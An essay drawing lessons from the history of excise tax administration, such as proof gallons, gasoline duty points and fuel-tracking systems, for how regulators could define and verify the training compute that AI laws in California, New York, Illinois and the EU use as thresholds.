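# Lessons from excise tax administration for verifiable accounting of AI compute

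## What an excise is and what AI laws ask about training compute

An excise is a tax on making or selling particular goods inside a country. Governments usually charge it per physical unit, such as a gallon or pound, and collect it from the producer, who recovers it in the price. An excise applies to only a few products, today mostly alcohol, tobacco and motor fuel, whereas a general sales tax applies to nearly everything and a customs duty applies to goods that cross the border. Producers owe more tax when they report more output, so excise offices have spent centuries counting goods that their makers have good reason to under-report.

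Lawmakers have recently given regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) a similar counting problem. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union impose obligations on AI developers according to how much computation they used to build a model. Developers do the counting themselves, and they have fewer obligations if the total is below a threshold.

### Why beer, soap and spirits

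England's Parliament introduced its excise in 1643 to pay for its army in the civil war, starting with beer, cider, spirits and soap. It soon added meat, fish, clothes and leather, and people hated the tax. In 1647 a crowd rioting over the meat duty burned down the excise office at Smithfield in London. The tax survived, and later governments tried it on glass, candles, paper, bricks and many other goods. They repealed most of those duties in the nineteenth century, which left the short modern list.

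Carvajal (2004), reviewing William Ashworth's history *Customs and Excise*, explains that soap, candles, beer and leather suited the tax because people kept buying them when the price rose. This made the revenue reliable, which let the government borrow. Charging the producer also hid the tax from consumers.

Officers also had to see the goods, and they could visit one large brewery far more easily than a thousand kitchens. In Ashworth's account, officers specified and watched the steps of manufacture in glassmaking, brewing, tanning and distilling, and the system encouraged large, centralised works that were easy to observe. If that is right, the small number of producers was partly a result of the tax. Carvajal finds the argument important but wants figures on how far regulation changed the size and profits of the taxed trades, so the effect is better treated as plausible than as measured.

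### The working parts

To tax a cask of spirits, the law has to define a unit precisely enough that two officers measuring the same cask calculate the same tax. The American unit is the proof gallon, which is one gallon of spirits at 50% alcohol by volume, or the equivalent amount of alcohol. Because the unit measures alcohol, a distiller who adds water gets more liquid but owes no more tax.

The law also needs a duty point, the moment or place in the supply chain at which the tax becomes due and the quantity is fixed. For spirits, that could be the still or the warehouse door years later. Late in the eighteenth century, Britain began sending imported wine and tobacco straight into warehouses under excise control, with duty payable only on removal. Merchants came to like this because they could put off paying until they had a buyer.

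Excise offices use licensing to know where to look. In England it was illegal to make excisable goods without a licence, so every lawful distillery was on a list. A related device is the bonded premises, a registered place where a firm with a financial guarantee may make or store taxable goods before it pays the tax.

Someone must then measure the taxed goods. English excise officers, known as gaugers, made regular rounds of brewers, maltsters, distillers and tobacco merchants and left vouchers stating the duty owed. From 1816 to 1980, they measured the strength of spirits with the Sikes hydrometer, a float that sinks further in stronger liquor.

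Once the cask leaves the distillery, the tax office has to track its movement, typically with a document that travels with the goods, so that it can match what one site sends out to what another takes in. Officials also compare records that ought to agree: grain bought against spirit declared, the capacity of the still against its reported output, and stock against sales. An audit checks whether those records are true, and it can cover the tax office's own staff as well as the taxpayer (English supervisors made spot checks on their gaugers). Finally, a penalty has to make under-reporting a worse bet than paying the tax.

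Each of these has little effect alone. Even an excellent hydrometer is no use against an unregistered still, and comparing two sets of records is no check on a distiller who wrote both.

### Training runs, chips and FLOP

The AI models that these laws cover consist of very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that produces or further develops those parameters. The developer feeds in data, and the software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, such as the answer to a question.

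Producing one answer takes far less computation than training a model. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and that its inference can in time use several orders of magnitude more computation than its training. Training and inference can run on much the same AI chips, which are processors specialised for this sort of arithmetic. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections.

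People in the field use "compute" both for the hardware and for the work it does. The laws measure the work, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. FLOP is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The journal article compares the total to the distance a car has covered and the chip's speed to how fast the car goes.

Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations, the figure in the American state laws, would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or some 10,000 chips running at top speed for a year. Chips run below top speed in real training, so the true requirement would be larger.

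A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

### Why count compute at all

The case for counting training compute is mostly practical, although compute does not show whether a model is dangerous, which is what a regulator most wants to know. Researchers have found fairly steady relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and the size of its errors, and models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable. Greater capability can mean greater harm if someone misuses the model or it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Large training runs are so expensive that a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

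Heim and Koessler make two more claims that bear on under-reporting. They argue that dodging the threshold is largely self-defeating, since a developer who trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model. They also argue that outsiders, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, could verify how much compute a developer used without learning its trade secrets.

The first claim looks weaker than the second, partly because of the paper's own evidence. It cites estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) usually used about 1% of the main run's compute as of 2024. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found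 this gain equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. A fixed threshold will therefore let through increasingly capable models, and some models trained with little compute may be dangerous anyway.

Both works recommend that regulators use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and update the threshold as the technology changes. They also recommend basing a developer's obligations for those models on tests of the models themselves.

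### What the four laws require

A US executive order of October 2023 set the first legal compute threshold. It required companies to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report computing clusters above a certain capacity. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. By December 2026, three states had put the same 10^26 threshold into statutes.

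| Law | Status | Threshold | Compute figure the developer must supply | Routine outside check of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | None so far | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | First disclosure duty 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | None so far | None |
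| EU AI Act | In force, amended July 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice of crossing the threshold; compute in technical documentation | None, though the Commission can investigate |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the model for the other states. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the compute used for any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training such a model and intends to use that much compute, so it can qualify before reaching the threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier obligations.

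When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a report giving, among other things, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and its intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these requirements includes reporting how much compute the developer used, even though compute determines who is covered.

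The statute also sets up no routine for checking whether a company has placed itself on the correct side of 10^26. That is a little odd, given that outside accountants often already audit revenue, the other number in the definitions. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (November 2026), describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It also treats which companies the policy should cover as one of the choices still to be made in implementing it.

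The legislature recognized this difficulty and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition nearly word for word. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's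 names, addresses, principal owners and contacts. It need not include compute, but the office can prescribe what else goes into the statement and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for a compute figure without a new statute.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold and a similar disclosure statement, and it requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor examines compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, a section that does not require a compute figure.

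The European Union goes further. Article 51(2) of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". As Heim and Koessler explain, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Annex XI also requires the provider's technical documentation to include the computational resources used in training, and the provider must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself, but the Act does not require routine audits of the compute figure.

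The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its main effects as later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts eleven changes and reports that none rolled back anything already in force. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the 10^25 presumption should still stand.

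### Revenue and notice

Excise offices count goods to raise money from a great many transactions. Duty is due on every gallon, so each one matters equally. AI regulators count compute because they want notice of a few very large training runs. The California Legislature said it aimed to follow the leading edge of AI research and warn officials and citizens of serious dangers from the most advanced systems, while sparing smaller companies. None of these laws imposes a charge per FLOP. New York charges large developers, but only for their share of the oversight office's running costs.

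## Defining the unit: proof gallons and training operations

To tax spirits by the proof gallon, excise offices had to measure both the volume in the cask and how much of it was alcohol.

Measuring the volume of spirits in a barrel required some geometry because barrels bulge, and measuring their strength was harder. *Gauging a State* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, argues that the English state's interest in taxation drove the refinement of cask measuring in the seventeenth century.

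### Proof

A hydrometer measures specific gravity, which is a liquid's density relative to water. Alcohol is less dense than water, so stronger spirits have a lower specific gravity. According to *Spirituous Liquors*, an article in the 1815 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, manufacturers kept trying to cheat the test by mixing in substances that made their liquor denser without spoiling the taste, so that it seemed weaker and was charged less duty. Officers worked just as hard to detect the additives.

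Calculating alcohol content from density was awkward too, because alcohol and water shrink when mixed. Eighteen gallons of each make about 35 gallons, not 36. The shrinkage is greatest when the parts are roughly equal, and the excise officers chose that mixture as their standard, calling it proof spirit. According to the Britannica article, they chose it because any other liquor, stronger or weaker, would seem slightly stronger than it was when judged against this standard, so the error always favoured the revenue.

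The board of excise then defined the standard indirectly, by the weight of a diluted spirit. It mixed six gallons of proof spirit with one of water, found that a gallon of the mixture weighed 7 pounds 13 ounces, and declared any spirit of that weight to be one part in seven under proof. The official hydrometer, made by a Mr Clarke, came with weights for different dilutions, and the board chose this dilution partly because it was the only one of them that weighed a whole number of ounces per gallon. Dicas and Quin later made instruments that the article describes as much better, but Clarke's still had legal authority when the article was written.

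Temperature also affected the measurement. According to the article, alcohol expands by about 2.3% between 40°F and 80°F, while water expands by only 0.3%. A cask gauged on a hot day would therefore seem to hold more liquid, at a higher strength, than the same cask in winter, and without a correction the distiller would owe more tax on it.

The excise and the distillers both had money at stake. In response to an application to the Royal Society, Sir Charles Blagden and a Mr Gilpin settled the matter by experiment in the early 1790s. They mixed alcohol and water by weight, which does not change with temperature, and left each mixture sealed for at least a month so that it would finish shrinking. They then weighed a fixed volume of it at 5°F intervals from 30°F to 100°F, repeating each experiment at least three times. With the resulting tables, an officer could look up a spirit's strength from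 its density and temperature.

The U.S. Congress's 1868 *An Act imposing Taxes on distilled Spirits and Tobacco* defined proof spirit in one sentence, as liquor containing half its volume of alcohol, with the alcohol having a specific gravity of 0.7939 at 60°F. The tax was fifty cents per proof gallon. The commissioner of internal revenue chose the hydrometers and could order distillers to install meters, such as Tice's, so distillers could not choose instruments that read in their favor.

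Although the unit was precise, the Act favored the government by taxing each gallon of spirits below proof as if it were at full proof and by counting part of a gallon as a whole one. A distiller with a hundred gallons at 40% alcohol, equal to 80 proof gallons, owed $50 rather than $40.

### Two formulas for a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to count training operations from either the model's design or chip usage.

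The first needs only the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the total is therefore roughly

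C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The second formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Utilisation is the soft number here. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of an image model had published its chip-hours (200,000), but the Commission had to assume a utilisation of 50%. If the true figure was 30%, the estimate of 10^23 FLOP is too high by two-thirds.

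Now take an invented model with 600 billion parameters, trained on 24 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (6 × 10^11) × (2.4 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP

which is below the American threshold of 10^26.

The chips may have done more work than this. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation* explains that developers commonly store some activations and recalculate the rest when they need them. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total by a third, to 8 × P × D, or 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP. This increase is in line with the maximum overhead given in Vizuara AI's *Activation Checkpointing Deep Dive*, a teaching page. About 37,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would take 90 days to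 do this much work at 40% utilisation.

So the same run can fall on either side of 10^26, depending on whether repeated operations are counted, without anyone lying or making an arithmetical mistake. Full recomputation is the extreme case, and NVIDIA advises trying a selective version first, but repeating just under half of the forward pass would be enough to exceed 10^26. The hardware formula can also leave out the repeated operations. An engineer who counts only the operations the model strictly needed will put utilisation at 30% instead of 40%, and the formula then gives 8.6 × 10^25 as well.

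The American statutes count the operations used in training but do not mention recomputation, so this developer could probably defend either total. The choice would not matter in Europe, since the run is far above 10^25 operations by either count.

A distiller's duty rose in proportion to strength, so a 3% error in measurement changed the duty on every cask by about 3%. An error in counting compute has a legal effect only for the few models near the threshold, where it can determine which side a model falls on. It would therefore make sense to accept rough figures in general and demand precision only near the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of large AI developers, similarly suggests starting with a quick estimate from the hardware and using the result to help decide whether a more exact one is worth the effort.

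### What belongs in the count

Recomputation is only one of the things a developer might include or leave out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that compute has no generally accepted accounting standard, whereas money does. The most systematic attempt at the principles behind one comes from Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They propose seven:

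1. Count all the compute and technical costs that went into developing the model, including discarded versions and any "teacher" model whose outputs helped to train it.
2. Leave out whatever went into open models and datasets that the developer got free from others. Regulators may still want to count anything the same developer released shortly beforehand, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model to get the first half exempted.
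3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material from the data, so that the threshold does not discourage it.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures are not practical to obtain.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the rules. Human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot, so a developer can trade one against the other.
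7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

They worry mainly about gaming. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop but left out the training of the teacher model R1. DeepSeek had not published R1's cost at that point, so they were guessing at the size of the gap when they called the real total "much greater", but the omission is a fair example of how a narrow count can mislead.

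The European Commission instead starts by asking whether the computation contributed to the model's capabilities. The AI Act's recitals already include pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it need not count compute used for research that helped only because people learned something from it.

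| Item | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | Grey area, to be explained in the report | Not counted if only people learned from them | No specific rule |
| Discarded versions of the model | Counted | No separate rule; the exclusion for lessons learnt may cover them | Not counted |
| Synthetic data | Counted if the developer made or bought it | Counted, with rejected samples, unless public | No specific rule |
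| Fine-tuning | Counted, unless only to reduce societal risk | Counted | No specific rule; only the best variant need be reported |
| Training a teacher model | Counted | Not counted | No specific rule |
| Recomputation | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Number formats | No specific rule | All operations count equally | All operations count equally |
| Tolerance | Reasonable estimates | 30% | Approximations that change the total by under 5% |

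The Commission's treatment of teacher models is a bit odd, because it counts the compute used to generate private training data with a teacher but not the compute used to train that teacher, even if the training took far more. If the threshold is meant to track capability, the Commission and the Forum have the better argument for excluding recomputation, because repeating a calculation to save memory does not make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions create loopholes. Their objection is stronger against excluding discarded versions, since a developer may well have trained several models to pick the best.

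The 30% tolerance is wide enough that a provider could estimate 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when its actual compute is at the European threshold, and the estimate would still be acceptable. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty, which gives an investigator a record to check. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, confirms that they will guide enforcement.

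In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting everything that directly updates a deployed model's parameters, then allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria. They admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, so any list like the one above will quickly become outdated.

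### Experiments and final runs

The choice about experiments involves much larger quantities than recomputation does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) compares three companies' total research and development (R&D) spending on compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Denain and Wu work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

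| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on things like small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, the totals come from stock-market filings. The costs of the final runs are estimates with wide error bars, converted from FLOP into dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%.

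These are also shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with more waiting and failed jobs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Still, a developer's total could be several times as large under a law that counts all R&D compute as under one that counts only final runs. The Commission's rules fall between the two, since they count compute used to generate private synthetic data but leave out most experiments.

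The definition of a training operation affects how to read companies' own figures. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Readers had to ask what the number covered. A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* that it included post-training, the fine-tuning and other training that follow the main run. Comparing it with another company's figure would also require knowing how each company counted synthetic data and recomputation.

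Anthropic has also recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would not settle what to count, and the same dispute would arise over models trained with a tenth as much compute.

### Measuring a finished product

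A gauger could sample a finished cask and measure the spirit's strength without relying on the distiller's records. An AI inspector with access to a finished model can count its parameters, but cannot tell from it how many tokens the developer trained it on, how many versions came before it or how much synthetic data went into it. Those numbers have to come from records made during development.

The hardware formula relies less on the developer's word, because a cloud company or data centre can report how many chips ran and for how long. But it counts all the work the chips did. Someone has to subtract recomputation, evaluations and failed experiments to reach the total under the Commission's definition, and the obvious source for those figures is the developer's logs. The definition that best tracks capability is therefore harder to check than a cruder one that counts everything.

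Number formats complicate the count further, because chips run faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. Denain and Wu take the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip as 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 for 8-bit ones. An auditor who knows the chip-hours but assumes the wrong format could get the number of operations wrong by about half. Counting all operations equally is also rather like charging duty by the gallon of liquid, whatever its strength, though the Frontier Model Forum defends it, arguing that capability depends mainly on the number of operations.

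Counting chip-hours instead of operations is one way around this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their compute in chip-hours and convert the figures for different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The hypothetical run above would come to 80 million chip-hours on its own chips, whether or not the definition included recomputation, and nobody would need to know the utilisation. However, an inefficient developer would have a higher total than an efficient one for the same training. Somebody would also have to set the conversion ratios between chips, and companies would have as much of a stake in those as distillers had in the hydrometer. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios alongside their figures.

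## Where in the supply chain to measure, and who must report

Once the law defines a unit, it must also specify where in the supply chain to measure and which companies must report. The American gasoline tax shows how much these choices can matter. In 1959 Congress moved the duty point, where the tax falls due, towards the consumer, which let criminals steal the tax. In 1986 Congress moved it back towards the refinery.

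Before 1959, refiners and importers owed the federal gasoline tax when they sold to a wholesaler. The wholesaler reimbursed them and then had to wait for its own customers to pay. Oil companies that did their own wholesaling owed nothing until they sold to a filling station, so they kept the money for longer. To remove this advantage, Congress let independent wholesalers count as "producers" too. A wholesaler could register with the Internal Revenue Service, buy gasoline tax-free and sell it tax-free to any other registered firm. The tax was due only when a registered firm sold to a buyer without a registration number, such as a filling station.

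### Daisy chains

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report to the Congress on Evasion of the Federal Gasoline Excise Tax* (1987) describes the result. Suppose company A buys a load of gasoline tax-free and sells it on paper to company B, which sells it to company C. C sells it to a filling station at a price that includes the tax, keeps the tax and disappears. The gasoline itself goes straight to the station. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Status of Efforts to Curb Motor Fuel Tax Evasion* (1992) that people called this a daisy chain and C the "burn company".

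The station's books could look in order because they showed a purchase with the tax included. To find C, an auditor had to trace every sale of the gasoline, and might then find only a post office box for a company with no assets and officers living abroad. The IRS examined 7% of the gasoline tax returns for fiscal year 1986 and proposed $36 million in extra tax and penalties. In July 1986, a witness in federal protection told a House subcommittee that he had made $8 million a week from evaded federal, state and local taxes, in a gasoline business he ran with an organized crime family.

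Nobody knew the total loss. The Treasury combined state figures with assumptions to estimate it at $250 million a year, including $100 million from organized schemes. GAO cited estimates of over $1 billion from the mid-1980s, and found no reliable statistics for 1992 either.

In October 1987 the House approved a bill that would have let wholesalers keep buying tax-free if they posted a bond or otherwise proved they could pay. The Treasury objected that a bond helps only once the IRS knows who owes the tax, and the chain was designed to make that hard to find out. Vetting applicants more strictly would not have been enough either, because criminals could bribe or coerce honest dealers into registering, or buy their certificates.

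### Moving the duty point to the terminal

From January 1988, the tax fell due when gasoline left the refinery or, if it moved in bulk to a terminal, when it left the terminal. Terminals are large storage depots that receive fuel by pipeline, barge or ship and load it into trucks. Paper sales further down the chain no longer affected the tax, because somebody had already paid it.

The Treasury expected the number of taxpayers to fall from about 8,200 to between 200 and 300. *Statement of Mary E. Peters* (2002), Senate testimony by the head of the Federal Highway Administration, put the actual fall at about 8,000 to 1,000. The difference may be partly due to a later rule that moved liability from the terminal operator to the "position holder", the company that has fuel in the terminal's storage, because one terminal can have several position holders.

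Congress could have taxed gasoline further upstream, at the refinery. GAO calculated that about 318 refiners and importers would then pay over 90% of the tax, and they would probably have better records and sounder finances than the firms downstream. But companies would have to pay the tax before they had sold the gasoline, which would cost them an estimated 2 to 4 cents a barrel, or at most a tenth of a cent a gallon. The American Petroleum Institute put the industry's total cost at $100 million.

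Peters gave a better reason to collect the tax at the terminal rather than the refinery: refiners do not know how buyers will use the fuel. Diesel for a truck is taxable, while much the same liquid is exempt if it heats a house. Collecting at the refinery would have led to an overwhelming number of refund claims.

An IRS task force wanted to move the tax even further upstream, to crude oil as it entered the refinery. GAO pointed out that the amount of gasoline in a barrel of crude depends on the oil and the refinery, so the IRS would have to estimate the amount of taxable product before it was made. There were also more sellers of crude than refiners, so the IRS would have had more companies to monitor.

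### What the move did to revenue and prices

New York had already moved its own duty point to the moment fuel entered the state, and GAO reports that its collections rose by 19.6% in the first year. Other states mostly saw the substantial gains they expected too. The exception was Florida, which had shown little sign of organized evasion before. This pattern fits the explanation that the gains came from stopping evasion, but the Treasury did not adjust the state figures for changes in fuel prices or sales.

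The federal government moved collection of the diesel tax to the terminal in 1994. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996) reports that collections rose by $1.2 billion that year, or 22.5%, excluding the effect of a tax rate increase, while highway use grew by only about 2.2%. The Treasury attributed $600 million to $700 million of the rise to better compliance. However, Congress had also required suppliers to dye untaxed diesel, and inspectors were checking for dyed fuel on the roads, so this estimate does not isolate the effect of moving the collection point.

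State diesel taxes offer a better comparison, because states collected them from companies at different points in the supply chain and some states changed their rules. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016), in *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, used this variation to estimate how the collection point affected pass-through, the share of a tax that is included in the price consumers pay. They found that pass-through rose substantially when states moved collection upstream from retailers, and tax revenue rose too, although in simple economic models it makes no difference who hands over the money.

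Evasion would explain both results. Suppose the tax is 20 cents a gallon and filling stations evade it on half their sales. They then pay an average of 10 cents a gallon in tax, and competition will lead them to pass some of the saving on to customers. If the supplier has to pay the tax before the fuel reaches the station, the price will reflect all 20 cents.

This is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. But states choose when to change their rules, and may do so when evasion is especially bad or while they are toughening enforcement in other ways, so another state might gain less. The price data are also useful because they do not depend on what taxpayers reported, but a regulator counting training compute has no such price to check.

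### Two reports on the same fuel

Evasion continued after the duty point moved. Peters described barges unloading into trucks before they reached a terminal, and reported that officials believed daisy chains had moved into jet fuel, which could still leave the terminal untaxed. In 1998, Congress paid for the IRS to build a system that would track the fuel itself.

The IRS's *4.24.17 Excise Summary Terminal Activity Reporting System (ExSTARS) Compliance Examination Procedures* (2025) describes a system in which terminal operators report every month all the liquid products they received and sent out. Pipeline, barge and ship operators separately report what they delivered to each terminal or collected from it. The companies that owe the tax file quarterly returns. The IRS compares the reported volumes with the returns and passes significant discrepancies to its excise staff, who decide whom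 to examine.

If a barge delivers 500,000 gallons to a terminal and the terminal leaves the delivery out of its report, the barge operator's report will still include it. If both report it but the fuel's owner pays tax on only 400,000 gallons, the owner's return will not match the fuel that left the terminal. Neither the terminal nor the barge operator generally owes the tax, so they have less reason to lie than the owner. They could still collude, and the Treasury warned in 1987 that organized crime controlled or influenced some large terminals.

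According to the IRS's *4.24.18 Excise Case Selection* (2023), a Joint Operations Center combines these reports with data from other federal agencies, states and outside suppliers, and searches for suspicious patterns. Plans for the center included using Energy Department figures on fuel production and Army Corps of Engineers records of barges passing through river locks.

Getting companies to send reports was easier than using them. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Fuel Excise Tax Compliance Program Has Made Significant Progress* (2009) found that the IRS had declared the reporting system running in April 2001 but did not start matching data until April 2006. The main obstacle was that terminals and carriers reported about 30% of their 6 million to 9 million monthly transactions on paper, and typing those in would have cost too much. Until 2005 the penalty for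 failing to report properly was $50, and some companies paid it because complying would have cost more. Congress raised the penalty to $10,000.

By April 2008, the IRS had assessed about $135 million in extra tax from this work. Congress had given it almost $160 million for the system and related enforcement since 1999, and fuel taxes were bringing in $30 billion to $40 billion a year. IRS managers suggested that they had found few cases because most of the allegations behind their searches were untrue. They may have been right, and companies may also have paid more tax because they knew about the reports. But estimates of evasion ran from $1 billion a year to 25% of revenue, so nobody could tell whether the IRS was finding few cases because evasion was rare. The inspector general wanted a reliable estimate, but the IRS agreed only to study whether it could make one.

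The system also had a gap upstream, because refineries did not have to file the reports that terminals did. IRS managers told the auditors that this was a significant problem in tracking fuel. According to the IRS manual of August 2025, terminals are still the only registered facilities that must file.

### Where someone could count compute

Fuel tax is due only once, so Congress had to choose a single point in the supply chain at which to impose it and accept the drawbacks of that choice. A regulator that only wants information can ask for reports at several points without charging anyone twice or making any company pay early.

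Very few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and most of them are well known, so an AI regulator would start with far fewer companies than the 8,200 excise taxpayers. Moving the reporting duty upstream would therefore do little to reduce the number of companies that report. Its main value would be a second record, from a company with less to gain from a low figure.

Five kinds of company could supply one. The entry for cloud providers below draws on detailed published research, which the next part describes. The other entries are inferences from what each company sells or does.

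| Who reports | How many | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A handful | Number and type of chips sold, and the first buyer | Where the chips end up, and whether anyone uses them |
| Electricity supplier | Many nationally, but usually few per site | Energy delivered to the site | What the computers did, and power generated on site |
| Data-centre operator | Every owner of a large site | Chips or racks installed, power drawn | Tenants' work, if it only rents out space |
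| Cloud provider | Few at the largest scale | Customer, chip-hours, probable type of work | Training data, and the customer's use of other providers |
| Developer | Few above the threshold | Parameters, tokens, number formats, purpose of each run | Little, but it has the most reason to under-report |

Counting chips at the maker is rather like taxing crude oil, because the product's final use is still undecided. The maker knows how many chips it sold, but buyers could use them to train a model, run one for customers or leave them in a warehouse. The maker's sales records could support a chip registry, but could not establish that anyone had crossed a training threshold. Electricity records have a similar weakness, although they do show that something was running.

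The data centre is a closer match to the fuel terminal. There are far fewer large data centres than users of AI, and once the chips are running, someone on site or at the cloud company can observe how they are used.

The daisy chain also suggests tying the report to the place where the chips run. Fuel criminals exploited a tax that followed ownership on paper while the gasoline went elsewhere. Computing capacity can also change hands on paper, since a company that rents chips may sublet them, and the bill may then not name the developer. A report from the data center would record the work regardless of how many contracts were involved, though an investigator would still have to find out whose work it was.

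### Cloud providers as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest proposal for using a company other than the developer. It argues that cloud companies and other suppliers of large-scale computing should act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks verify customers' identities and keep records of payments.

Providers would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify certain claims that customers make to regulators, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues would often leave the usage records with the provider until a government used an existing legal power to request them. A very large training run might trigger a report automatically.

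Providers already collect much of the data this needs, because they have to know whom to bill and for how many chips, and they monitor their hardware to keep it working. The proposal concludes that providers could probably use such data to tell large-scale training from inference and to calculate how much compute a job consumed. If so, a provider could check whether a customer that reported no training run above the threshold had done one.

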